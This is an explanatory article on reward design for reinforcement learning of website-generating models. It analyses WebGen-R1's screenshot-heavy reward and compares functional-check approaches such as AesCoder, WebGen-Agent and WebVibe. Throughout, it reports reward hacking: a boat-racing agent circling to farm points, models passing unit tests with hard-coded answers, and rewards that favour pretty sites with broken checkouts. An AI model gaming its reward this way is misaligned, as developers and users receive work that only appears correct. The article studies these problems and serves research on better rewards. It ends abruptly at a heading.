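# Reward design for outputs that cannot be checked automatically, and the risk of optimising a proxy

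## Why unit tests cannot grade a website or a design

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and short pieces of code, developers can often compute the reward exactly by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running a unit test, a small program that checks one piece of code against a known correct result. But according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading by written criteria, no program can verify correctness in the vast majority of real-world tasks. To train on those tasks, developers have to build a substitute score, and this work is called reward design.

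Tests can check part of a generated website's quality because a website is code. But people also look at the site and click through it, and tests are not enough to judge that experience, for two different reasons.

### A small online shop

Suppose someone asks a model for a small online shop that sells handmade mugs, with a product page, a basket and a checkout, in a calm style that suits the craft. A developer can write unit tests for the function that calculates the price. Two mugs at £12 each plus £4 for delivery must come to £28, and other tests can cover awkward cases such as an empty basket or an expired discount code. These tests run in milliseconds and nobody disputes the results. But they don't check whether the mugs stay in the basket when the customer moves from the product page to the checkout, whether the layout is clear, or whether the style suits the brief.

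In *UI2App*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six models screenshots of existing web applications and asked for working versions. They compared two of the generated shops by pressing "Add to Cart" twice and then opening the basket page. The shop written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted the items and kept them on the basket page. The shop written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched the screenshots more closely, but its basket did not update. A correct price function would pass its unit tests in either shop, so those tests would not detect the broken basket.

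Many modern websites run as a single program in the browser. When the user opens a new page, the program discards the old page's components, including any shopping basket stored in them. The basket must be stored outside the page to persist, but the product page's own code can look complete without this. On interactions that must persist when the user changes page, five of the six models scored at most 3.5 out of 100, and the best scored 15.8. A grading model assigned those scores from source code and screenshots. Human testers who used 45 of the applications ranked the six models in the same overall order.

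The models in that study had to guess the intended behaviour from static pictures, so they would probably have done better with a written brief. But written instructions do not remove the problem. WebGen-Bench is a benchmark of written website tasks with 647 interface checks. *WebViSE* (2026) reports that sites by Claude Opus 5 fully passed 245 of these checks, partly passed another 245 and failed 157.

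### Right answers that are expensive to check

Whether the basket survives is a question of cross-component functionality, which means whether separate parts of an application, such as pages, forms and stored data, work together correctly. Such questions have right answers. *WebTestPilot* (2026) describes a tool for testing websites against a written specification, and includes a check that the tool generated for this case. The check looks in the current basket for the title of every product that was there before, plus the one just added, and compares quantity and price. It then compares the new subtotal with the old subtotal plus the price of the added goods. This check is as definite as any unit test, but before it can run, something must build and start the site, open a browser, find and press the right button, change page and read the numbers off the screen.

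Testing one such path is practical, but a shop has a great many. If ten things can vary (product, quantity, delivery country, discount code and so on) and each can take four values, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes exhaustive testing as nearly always impossible. But in NIST's studies most failures depended on one or two conditions, progressively fewer on three or more, and hardly any on more than six, so testers can find most failures without trying every combination. The mug shop has 720 pairs of values to cover, and a single run covers 45 of them. These counts leave out faults that depend on the order in which a customer adds items, removes them, goes back and reloads, such as a basket that vanishes when the page changes.

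Defects also hide one another. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out that one broken button on the entry page can block everything behind it, while a static checker can still credit the code for the blocked features. A unit test calls a function by its name, but a website tester cannot assume any particular implementation. A basket may be a separate page or a drawer that slides in from the side, and a search box may respond to the Enter key, a button or every keystroke. Chen and colleagues accept all of these search boxes as valid.

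A GUI testing agent, a model that operates a running application by clicking and typing and reports what worked, can cope with such variety. But when a check fails, Liu and colleagues note, either the shop lacks the feature or the agent failed to find it. Their agent may also take up to 100 steps per application. That is tolerable for a benchmark that grades each site once, but training that samples 16 shops for each of 1,000 briefs would need up to 1.6 million steps for a single pass. In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reject GUI agents as a training reward because of their cost and delay, and add that the agents' mistakes would make the reward noisy.

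### Qualities with no agreed right answer

More testing would eventually show whether the basket works, but not whether the shop looks calm. Two competent designers could answer the same brief with quite different pages, and a third might prefer either. The brief may not settle the choice, since 63.4% of the 369 real user requests that Liu and colleagues collected did not fully specify what the user wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, concludes that automatic checks usually capture only a narrow notion of quality and that subjective tasks still need human feedback.

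How an application looks predicts little about how well it works, so a judgement of one is a poor substitute for a judgement of the other. Liu and colleagues scored aesthetics and usability separately for 17 models. When they averaged the scores for each model, the two correlated at 0.85, so stronger models tend to do better on both. Across individual applications, the correlation was only 0.36. The lower figure is the relevant one for training because a reward scores individual outputs. Automatic judges supplied both sets of scores, so noise in the judging may explain part of the weak correlation.

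Human raters can also miss faults. In the same study, people disagreed with the automatic scores on one of the 50 pairs of applications that the scores separated most clearly. In that pair, the rater chose a polished application that crashed on its main function over a plainer one that worked. This is a single case, but it suggests that people's preferences can depend on whether they only look at an application or also try to use it.

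### How a score changes a model

In the training loop, the model receives a prompt, such as the brief for the mug shop, and writes several different answers. The scoring rule gives each answer a reward. An update then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the loop repeats with other prompts.

A common version is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. It compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt:

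A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger the further the advantage is from zero. The method that GRPO replaced needed a second large model to estimate the normal score for a prompt. GRPO uses the group mean instead.

Suppose one of four versions of the shop fails to build and scores 0, while the other three score 4. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.73, so the broken version has an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. The update steers the model away from the failed build and favours the other three equally, even if only one of them has a working basket. If all four had scored 4, every advantage would be zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out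 that a group with identical scores contributes nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong. In the basic form of GRPO, every word fragment in an answer also shares the same advantage, so the update reinforces or discourages a good-looking header and a broken checkout button together.

Developers often add a KL penalty, a term that penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. For each sampled answer, the training program computes log(p/q), where p is the answer's probability under the current model and q is its probability under a frozen reference copy. The average of this value over the current model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. Training maximises the reward minus β times this divergence, and *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

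The case for such a penalty is that a score is most trustworthy near familiar behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulation that rewards average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speed goes with shorter journeys, so the score is sensible, but a policy that drives very differently may break that link. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the divergence as a budget that limits how hard training may push on the score. A weak penalty may not even keep training stable. In a test on number puzzles in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a run with a coefficient of 0.001 collapsed to zero reward at around step 900. The proposed explanation is that the penalty restrains average drift but allows individual updates that are too large.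 The test covered only that coefficient, and a larger one might have prevented the collapse.

### When the score stands in for the goal

The true objective, or true reward, is the quality people want. Developers can check it for some outputs, for instance by asking customers to use a shop and report back, but they cannot compute it for every output. Training instead maximises a score called the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the true reward minus the proxy reward the "proxy gap" and links the problems it causes to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value as a measure once people make it a target.

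The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to their reappearance. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. The rewards for hitting targets had changed which strategy was best, so the agent's learning had worked as it should.

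Circling in the lagoon is an example of reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward through a flaw in the reward while the true objective stalls or falls. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop improving the true objective. Aouad and colleagues treat the two terms as near-synonyms, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats over-optimisation of a learned reward as a special case of reward hacking. The distinction is useful because researchers can observe over-optimisation without knowing its cause, when the proxy reward keeps rising while quality levels off or falls, but they need to identify a flaw in the reward before calling it reward hacking.

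Formal definitions of reward hacking are harder to agree on. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable if there is any pair of policies, meaning ways of behaving, where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. Almost every proxy is hackable by that definition, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter one. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, since nobody would call an unrelated score a proxy. Hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. If training made the mug shop prettier but no better at keeping items in its basket, a customer might object, but this definition would count it as hacking only if the shop were worse overall than before.

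Computable checks are proxies too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists the boat alongside language models that pass unit tests with hard-coded answers. A price function that returns £28 whatever the basket contains would pass the first test described above. A developer can fix that test by adding cases with other totals, but no comparable list of cases exists for a calm style.

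### The parts of a website reward and the evidence about them

Developers who train models to build websites mainly use three kinds of feedback. Structural rules check the files without running them, for example to confirm that an online shop has the pages it needs and a valid configuration. Execution feedback comes from building the site, opening it in a browser and recording errors. Learned judgement comes from a model that rates screenshots or works through a written list of criteria. WebGen-R1, built by Jiang and colleagues, combines all three in one reward. A shop could score well on all three and still fail to save the items in a customer's basket. Code that never stores the items need not raise an error, and a screenshot of a full basket looks the same whether the items have been stored or only displayed. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*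 (2026) similarly argues that neither rule-based validation nor scoring by a model reflects well how a page behaves once it is running.

Researchers have studied how much this matters in practice in several ways. Some build a complete system and report whether its websites improve, though the judge that supplied the reward may also grade the results. Others compare automatic judges with people, which tests the judges on ordinary outputs but does not show how well they grade outputs that training has shaped to score well. Mathematical work and simulations can track the true objective exactly, because the researcher defines it. To study exploitation, researchers train a model against a reward with a suspected weakness and observe what it learns. Observing released models comes closest to what users encounter, but developers seldom publish the rewards they used, and someone who finds an attractive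 shop website with a broken checkout button cannot tell from the site alone whether the reward caused the fault.

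## How one system combines structure, execution and appearance in a single reward

WebGen-R1, which Jiang and colleagues described in April 2026, trains a small language model to write a complete website with several pages in a single response. The starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). DeepSeek-R1, one of the models it is compared with, has 671 billion. During training, a program checks each site's files, builds the site and takes screenshots, which OpenAI's GPT-4o grades. Nothing clicks on the site before it receives its reward. The reward formula is short enough that a reader can work out by hand which websites the training favours.

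### A template with open slots

WebGen-R1 uses a scaffold, a fixed and tested project template whose open slots the model fills in. The template is a standard starter project for React, a library for building pages from reusable components. It includes working settings for the tools that build the site, check its code and supply its styles. The prompt contains the template's files in full. The model must return the whole project as one structured document, with the complete contents of every file and the commands to install and start the site.

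For the mug shop, the model would write a product page, a basket and a checkout in one folder, shared parts such as a product card in another, and all its own styles in a single file. The prompt tells the model to use one library for complex interface parts and another for moving between pages. It forbids the model to import any file it has not written. If a brief requires user accounts or outside services, the model should normally simulate the server, so a checkout would accept an order without taking any money. The reasoning and the finished project go between separate pairs of tags, and the response cannot exceed 8,192 tokens (word fragments).

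These restrictions leave the model fewer ways to produce a project that cannot run. They also make automatic checking easier, because each file has an expected location. The drawback is that the results apply to one kind of website, written in one framework with a simulated server.

### Cheap checks before costly ones

Grading starts with a static check of the project's structure, required files, commands and content. A project that fails this check receives a reward of 0. If it passes, the grading program installs the libraries, builds the site, starts it and takes screenshots in a browser. A failure at any of these steps also results in a reward of 0. This is an execution gate, a rule that gives zero or minimal reward to outputs that fail to build, run or render. GPT-4o grades only the sites that pass every step.

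The order saves money because the cheapest checks reject broken sites before they reach GPT-4o. Before training, only 30.56% of the model's sites rendered on the test tasks. If the training tasks were similar, about seven in ten of its early attempts never reached GPT-4o. The saving shrinks as the model improves, because fewer sites fail the early checks. In *WebGrader*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from examples, and only 272 of its 3,200 sampled sites failed to build or render.

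A GUI testing agent would have been the last and most expensive stage, but Jiang and colleagues ruled it out because of its cost, delay and noise. The WebGrader run gives an idea of the cost, although its functional checks use browser scripts written by a model rather than a freely exploring agent. Those checks needed 32,463 model calls and 203 million input tokens. Grading appearance in the same run took 3,037 calls and 4.7 million tokens. Building a site took less than a second on average, but fully grading one took about 64 seconds.

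WebGen-R1 was trained for 400 steps with a batch size of 256. If the batch counts individual websites, that makes 102,400 sites, which would take about 1,800 hours to grade at WebGrader's speed. Many machines can share that work, and Chen and colleagues completed a much smaller run in about six hours on eight graphics processors. So functional checks need a lot of computing time but are feasible. The worry about noise also has some support, since a GUI grader in the WebGrader study caught only 60% of 160 planted faults.

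### How the reward adds up

A site that passes the gate receives

R = s_vis + 0.1 × s_func + 0.1 × s_cot

Here s_vis is GPT-4o's grade for the screenshots, from 0 to 5. The grading prompt lists four criteria: correct rendering, content that fits the brief, a balanced layout, and a modern and beautiful design. s_func is 1 if the running site logs no errors and 0 otherwise. s_cot is 1 if the response uses the required tags for its reasoning, regardless of the reasoning's quality.

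The visual grade contributes up to 5 points of the maximum reward of 5.2. Raising that grade by one point adds ten times as much reward as an error-free log. Because the prompt defines only whole-number grades, s_func can change the ranking only between sites with the same visual grade.

An error log is also a weak test of function. A checkout button with no code attached produces no error, and neither does a basket that never stores its items. The grading prompt includes a question about whether elements such as search bars are functional, and Jiang and colleagues point out that visible forms, menus and search boxes let the visual grade reflect some functionality. However, a search box that does not respond to input looks the same as one that works. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation from images and other inputs, similarly warns that rewards for visual resemblance can favour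 pages that look correct in a fixed window but fail when someone uses them.

Suppose the model writes four versions of the mug shop, all with the required reasoning tags. The first fails the static check. The second looks plain and logs errors. The third also looks plain but works throughout. The fourth is more attractive than the second and third, but its checkout button does nothing.

| Version of the shop | Visual grade | Error-free log | Reward | Advantage |
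|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the static check | none | none | 0 | −1.67 |
| Plain, logs errors | 3 | no | 3.1 | 0.30 |
| Plain, works throughout | 3 | yes | 3.2 | 0.36 |
| Attractive, dead checkout button | 4 | yes | 4.2 | 1.00 |

The mean reward is 2.625 and the standard deviation is about 1.58, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training reinforces the attractive shop, which cannot sell anything, almost three times as strongly as the one that works. Increasing the weight on s_func from 0.1 to 1 would not change the order, because the attractive shop also has a clean log and would receive the same bonus.

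How much each term matters depends on the rest of the group. If all four shops rendered with a grade of 3 and only one logged errors, the rewards would be 3.1, 3.2, 3.2 and 3.2. The shop with errors would have an advantage of −1.73, the same as the failed build in the earlier example. The small bonus can matter a great deal when grades tie. However, WebGen-R1 samples 16 sites per brief, and a tie across all 16 is less likely than a tie across four.

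The emphasis also shifts during training. At first most sites fail, so sites within a group differ mainly in whether they render. By the end nearly 96% render. If failures were independent, about half of all groups would contain none, and the model would learn from those groups mostly through differences in appearance.

Several later systems put more weight on behaviour. Chen and colleagues base 70% of the WebGrader reward on user journeys that pass in a browser and 30% on appearance. If the mug shop had four equally important journeys, the plain working version would score 4.4 out of 5, and the attractive version, whose checkout fails, would score about 3.8. *WebVibe* (2026) splits the reward equally between functional checks and visual similarity, but sets it to zero if the page does not render. *WebUIProof* (2026) combines build results, screenshots and interaction tests, and reports that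 rewards based on a single signal were insufficient.

### What training changed

Jiang and colleagues trained their model in two stages, using the 6,667 training briefs for websites released with *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They first had GPT-4.1 write websites for 600 of the briefs and trained the model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). They then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01. They evaluated the model on the benchmark's 101 separate test briefs, using a GUI agent to carry out the 647 checks. They also ran each training stage on its own.

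| Training | Valid rendering | Functional success | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.56% | 1.59% | 2.73 |
| Supervised only | 30.69% | 20.08% | 3.24 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26.82% | 18.23% | 3.06 |
| Both | 95.89% | 29.21% | 3.94 |

The two middle appearance scores are calculated from the study's reported percentage gains. Supervised training accounts for about two thirds of the total gain in functional success. Neither supervised training nor reinforcement learning improved rendering by itself, and reinforcement learning alone left it slightly below the starting level, even though every failed site received no reward.

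Jiang and colleagues suggest that the supervised examples give the model a sense of how a project should fit together, which reinforcement learning can then build on. A shortage of successful attempts probably does not explain why reinforcement learning failed on its own. If each attempt had an independent 30.56% chance of rendering, all 16 attempts in a group would fail only about 0.3% of the time. But failures may have clustered on particular briefs, in which case many groups would have contained no success to learn from.

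The appearance scores seem to leave out sites that failed to render. Even if every site from the starting model that rendered had scored 5 and every failure had scored 1, the average would have been 2.22, below the reported 2.73. If each failure counted as 0, the average would rise from 0.83 to 3.78 instead of from 2.73 to 3.94, mostly because more sites now render.

It is harder to tell whether functional success also leaves out sites that failed to render, and this affects what reinforcement learning appears to have added. If the figure covers only rendered sites, success across all tasks rose from about 6% after supervised training to 28% after both stages. If it covers all tasks, success among rendered sites fell from about 65% to 30%, which would mean that reinforcement learning got many more sites to render but that these worked poorly. The first reading is more plausible, because under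 the second the supervised 7-billion-parameter model would have almost matched the 69% success rate of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on rendered sites.

"Functional success" also covers more than whether a site's functions work. The study defines it as the share of tasks that pass every check, but breaks it down by type of check, which makes sense only if each check has its own score. Lu and colleagues score checks separately, with half credit for a partial pass. Of their 647 checks, 339 test operations such as submitting a form, 186 test the display of data and 122 test the design. In the WebGen-R1 evaluation, for example, one check tests whether a site's background colour is honeydew.

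After both stages of training, WebGen-R1 scored 54.92% on design checks, 30.43% on data display and 15.90% on operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.86%, 72.09% and 46.48%. WebGen-R1, the smaller model, came within eight points of Claude on design but scored only about a third as high on operations. One would expect this pattern from a reward that is based on screenshots and does not test interactions, although operations were the hardest category for nearly all the models in this breakdown.

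### How strong the comparison models were

WebGen-R1 had a higher average appearance score than any of the 15 models it was compared with, most of them released in 2025. It scored 3.94 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3.90, a difference that could come from about four of the 101 sites moving by one grade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's functional success rate was 57.72%, almost twice WebGen-R1's. DeepSeek-R1, which has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as WebGen-R1, had about the same functional success rate, at 30.25%.

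The high rendering rate partly reflects practice with the required format. Only 42.86% of DeepSeek-R1's sites rendered in this study, where a model had to deliver the whole project in one response. When Lu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 inside Bolt.diy, a tool that builds websites in several steps, sites failed to start in only 4.8% of the checks. A large model that does badly when it must deliver everything in one response may therefore still be able to build working websites.

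Supervised training can produce a similar functional score without this reward. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter starting model on 600 records of website building in Bolt.diy and reached 28.4%. A different vision model ran their checks, so the two methods may not be equally good. Jiang and colleagues left the fine-tuned model out of their comparison because it produced almost no functional websites when limited to one response.

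More recent models score higher on the same benchmark. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.3% for GPT-5.5 and 57.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. In the WebGrader study, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 68.2%. The studies used different evaluating agents, but WebGen-R1 is still better evidence of how this reward affects a small model than of how small models compare with the best ones.

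### Group size and reward weights

Both functional success and valid rendering improved at each step as the group grew from 2 sites per brief to 4, 8, 16 and 32. Functional success rose from 22.39% to 34.79% overall, and valid rendering from 90.98% to 98.27%. The main model used groups of 16, so its headline results are not the best in the study.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a larger group explores more varied websites and is more likely to contain a good one. The way GRPO calculates advantages may also contribute. In a group of two with different rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whatever the size of the gap. The lower-scoring site therefore receives −1 whether it logged one error or failed to build. Larger groups preserve more information about the size of the differences.

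Jiang and colleagues also tested 16 combinations of the weights on s_func and s_cot, setting each to 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Smaller weights on s_func generally went with better appearance and rendering, and often with better functional success. Large weights on s_func tended to reduce functional success when the weight on s_cot was small. Setting both weights to 0.1 gave the best overall result.

A stronger reward for error-free operation made the websites work less well. A likely explanation is that a simple page is a safer way to earn the bonus because it has fewer working parts that could log an error, but the study does not test this. Every combination kept the visual grade at full weight and measured function only by the error log, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger weight on tested behaviour would have helped.

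The choice of weights may also make the results look a little better than they would on new tasks. Measuring functional success requires prepared checks, and in this study only the test briefs had them. Jiang and colleagues therefore appear to have picked the best of 16 weight settings on the same briefs they used for the final results.

### GPT-4o as both reward and evaluator

To save money, Jiang and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o for every visual task in training and evaluation. The model therefore gave both the grades that training maximised and the appearance scores used to measure success. The reward prompt used in training also repeats WebGen-Bench's prompt for scoring appearance nearly word for word, and adds a grade of 0 for pages that fail to load or do not function at all.

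Training therefore raised GPT-4o's grades from 2.73 to 3.94, but the rise does not show how much improvement people would notice. If GPT-4o overrates certain colours, card layouts or large headings, the model could learn to use them, and the evaluation would count this as better design. The same bias could inflate the model's leads over other models, which had not been trained against GPT-4o's grades with this prompt.

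Lu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grades against those of people and two other models on sites from three generators. All ranked the generators in the same order, although GPT-4o's averages were 0.1 to 0.2 points above the human ones. This supports using GPT-4o to compare ordinary websites, but none of these generators had been trained to get high grades from it. Jiang and colleagues found that their reward correlated with the ratings of three developers, but a correlation across sites does not show whether human ratings rose as much as GPT-4o's during training.

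A test on unfamiliar briefs has the same limitation. Jiang and colleagues selected 119 requests from WebDev Arena, a site where people compare websites made by different models. Although these requests were much shorter than the training briefs, WebGen-R1 again received higher appearance scores than the baselines shown, which suggests that the learned style carries over to new requests. But GPT-4o was again the judge, and the requests had no prepared checks, so there was no functional score.

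A still image also gives any judge limited evidence. *WebViSE* omits the appearance score from WebGen-Bench in its evaluation because a static view cannot show effects that appear on scrolling or hovering, or when the page changes state. For example, a mug shop's site could receive a high grade for its opening screen even if its basket drawer covers the whole page when opened.

The functional score is more independent than the appearance score. GPT-4o also controlled the agent that tested the sites, but the agent had to operate each page and compare the outcome with a written expectation. Its verdicts played no part in the reward, so the model could not have learned to exploit them directly. The rise in functional success is therefore better evidence of real improvement than the rise in appearance, although some of the functional checks concern colours and styling.

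Using a different model for the final grades would reduce the problem. In the WebGrader study, GPT-5.4-mini graded appearance during training and GPT-5.4 graded it in the evaluation, but both come from OpenAI and may have similar biases. The choice of judge can also change the scores considerably. OpenAI's o4-mini received an average appearance score of 3.31 in the WebGen-R1 study and 2.49 in the WebGrader study, though the two studies generated their own sites and may have treated failed pages differently.

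## Checking that the parts of an application work together

WebGen-R1 measures function only through an error log, so a shop site loses no reward for a checkout button with no code behind it. Rewarding cross-component functionality requires pressing the button and checking what happens next. Developers have done this in three ways: with an agent that explores the finished page, with an agent that tests a site as a model builds it, and with a list of checks that a program prepares before the model writes any code.

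### An agent that explores the finished page

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, trained two small models to write single-page websites and named them AesCoder. The reward they published in October 2025 is

r = 0.1 × s_exec + 0.8 × s_static + 0.1 × s_interact

s_exec is 1 if the page's HTML code follows basic syntax rules and −1 if it does not. s_static is a grade from OpenAI's GPT-5, which looks at a screenshot of the full page and awards up to 40 points for following the brief, 30 for appearance and 30 for structure.

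s_interact comes from a GUI testing agent that runs on GPT-4o. The agent lists the interactions that seem most relevant to the brief, ranks them and tries the top N. It compares screenshots from before and after each one, and awards 1 if the page responded correctly and 0 if it did not. s_interact is the total. The instructions are fairly strict: opening a list earns nothing if the items in it do not respond, and typing into a search box does not count until the search changes the page. Xiao and colleagues limited N to 3 during training because GUI agents still had a low success rate.

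In the mug shop, the three interactions might be adding a mug, opening the basket and pressing the checkout button. These would catch a broken checkout button and probably an empty basket, but would leave no interactions for changing a quantity, entering a discount code or reloading the page. Each interaction also earns its own point, so a shop that counts the mug correctly but then loses it would still earn a point for the first click.

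How much these clicks matter depends on the scale of the screenshot grade. If the formula uses the grade on its 100-point scale, three successful interactions add 0.3 to the reward, less than the reward for raising the grade by half a point. If training first rescales the grade to a 0-to-1 range, the same three interactions add more than a third of the reward for a perfect screenshot.

The smaller AesCoder model, with 4 billion parameters, had an average interaction score of 0.67 before any training, 0.62 after supervised training and 1.04 after reinforcement learning. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the reward with a judge that read only the code, the score reached just 0.71. The higher score with the original reward could come from the screenshots, the clicking agent or both, because the code-only judge had neither.

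The benchmark that produced these scores uses the same GPT-5 and GPT-4o agents as the reward. Some of the rise may therefore reflect pages that are easier for these agents to use, for example because they have large, obvious buttons. People preferred AesCoder's pages in more than 55% of comparisons with each of two larger open models, but those comparisons did not include AesCoder's starting model, so they do not measure what training added. Even after training, the agent found only about one working interaction per page.

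### A score for each building step

AesCoder writes a page in one go and receives one reward for it. *WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a model build a site over up to 20 steps. At each step the model edits the files and a program starts the site. A vision model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B, then grades a screenshot from 0 to 5 and suggests improvements. Once the appearance is good enough, the coding model writes instructions for testing the requirements in the brief, and a GUI agent carries them out. The test receives a grade from 1 to 5, and any suggestions go back to the coding model for the next step.

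Training uses these grades as rewards. It adds the screenshot grade and the test grade for each step, then compares the total with those of all the other steps in five attempts at the same brief. Unlike basic GRPO, this method can reinforce one step and discourage the next. Suppose that a single attempt at the mug shop went as follows, and that its three steps were the whole comparison group:

| Step | Screenshot | Test | Reward | Advantage |
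|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a plain shop whose basket loses its items | 3 | 2 | 5 | −1.22 |
| Makes the basket keep its items | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.22 |
| Improves the style but breaks the checkout | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

If training had scored the whole attempt by its best step, all three steps would have been credited with a reward of 7, including the one that broke the checkout. Scoring each step separately avoids this, but a better appearance can still offset part of the penalty for a functional fault. The reward also measures the state of the site after a step rather than the change the step made, so a trivial edit to an already excellent shop would receive a high reward.

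Lu, Ren and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and measured it on WebGen-Bench, the benchmark with 647 interface checks. They also tried simpler versions of the reward:

| Training | Functional accuracy | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.9% | 3.4 |
| Screenshot grade for each step | 40.2% | 3.5 |
| Test grade for each step | 40.4% | 3.4 |
| Both grades, one reward per attempt | 42.5% | 3.5 |
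| Both grades for each step | 45.4% | 3.7 |

Used alone, the test grade and the screenshot grade differ in their effect on function by the equivalent of about one check, although one would expect the test grade to improve function more. Together they added 6.5 points to the supervised result, and more than half of that gain remained when each attempt received a single reward. Another version, which also credited each step with the rewards of later steps, brought no functional gain. The study gives one result for each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

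The vision model that graded the screenshots in training also ran the benchmark's functional tests, but GPT-4o, which scored appearance, was not used in the reward. The rise in appearance from 3.4 to 3.7 therefore has more independent support here than the rise in function. In the WebGen-R1 study, the rise in function had more independent support than the rise in appearance.

A tester's findings can also improve the code without training the model. When Lu, Ren and colleagues used the larger model DeepSeek-V3 to write the code, adding GUI tests to the screenshot feedback raised functional accuracy from 46.6% to 49.9%. The appearance score fell from 3.6 to 3.4, probably because some functional repairs damaged the design. Returning to earlier versions after repeated errors, and keeping the best version at the end, raised the appearance score above its original level.

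### Checks prepared in advance

*WebVibe*, from November 2026, trains models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to rebuild a multi-page site from a short description, pictures of its pages and a set of images. To create each training task, a language model drafts a plan that lists the site's pages, links and interactive parts, with a label and an expected result for each control. An ordinary program then confirms that every page is reachable and turns the plan into a contract, a fixed list of checks that a browser can replay.

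Another model then writes a reference site without seeing the contract. The system keeps the site only if it passes every check, then writes the description using only links and behaviour that the browser has confirmed. Writing the description last prevents a common fault in artificial training data, where the description asks for a feature that the example site lacks. The process produced 31,542 sites, each with its own contract.

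A navigation check clicks a visible link or button, confirms that the right page and heading appear, and then tests the browser's Back button. Other checks cover filters, search fields, tabs, accordions, carousels and forms. These pass only if something changes on the page beyond the control itself, the expected items appear and any excluded items disappear, so a filter button that only highlights itself fails.

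The reward is

R = g(0.5F + 0.5V)

Here g is 1 if the page is complete and renders without errors, and 0 otherwise. F is the fraction of checks that the site passes. V is a vision model's grade, from 0 to 1, for how closely the site matches pictures of the reference site, both when a page opens and after an action. Any state that the browser cannot reach counts as 0 in V, so a dead link can lower both F and V.

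For the mug shop, a contract could check that the checkout link opens the checkout, that Back returns to the product page, and that a search for "blue" hides the other mugs. But the six kinds of interactive part do not include a basket. If the basket lost its mugs before the checkout, the shop could still pass all of these checks, and would lose marks only if a reference picture showed a full basket. An exploring agent could find this fault even if nobody had planned a check for it.

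The 9-billion-parameter model improved on two benchmarks, Vision2Web and WebVibeBench. Vision2Web comes from other researchers and uses a GUI agent to test 66 projects. WebVibeBench has 200 new sites from the same process that produced the training data.

| Training | Vision2Web, functional score | WebVibeBench, checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.2 | 8.8% |
| Supervised only | 34.3 | 62.4% |
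| With GRPO, 100 steps | 43.4 | 64.2% |
| With GRPO and replay feedback, 100 steps | 50.5 | 66.2% |
| With GRPO and replay feedback, 200 steps | 55.2 | 72.0% |

Replay feedback identifies the click that failed, which no single-number reward does. For the worst attempts, a copy of the model receives a record of the failed action, with pictures of the attempt and the reference site before and after that action. The copy then reassesses each word fragment of the code, and training moves the original model towards the copy's choices. On Vision2Web, this added 7.1 points to GRPO over the same number of steps, while a text record without pictures added 3.3.

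It is less clear how much the functional checks contributed. On Vision2Web, GRPO raised the functional score by 9 points and the visual score by 15. *WebVibe* links these gains to g. After supervised training, the model tended to repeat blocks of code until it ran out of space, and the reward gave those unfinished pages 0. Part of the functional gain may therefore come from finishing more pages. The study compares training stages, types of replay feedback, and training data with and without browser verification, but it does not test the reward without F or with a different weighting of F against V.

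### False passes and false failures

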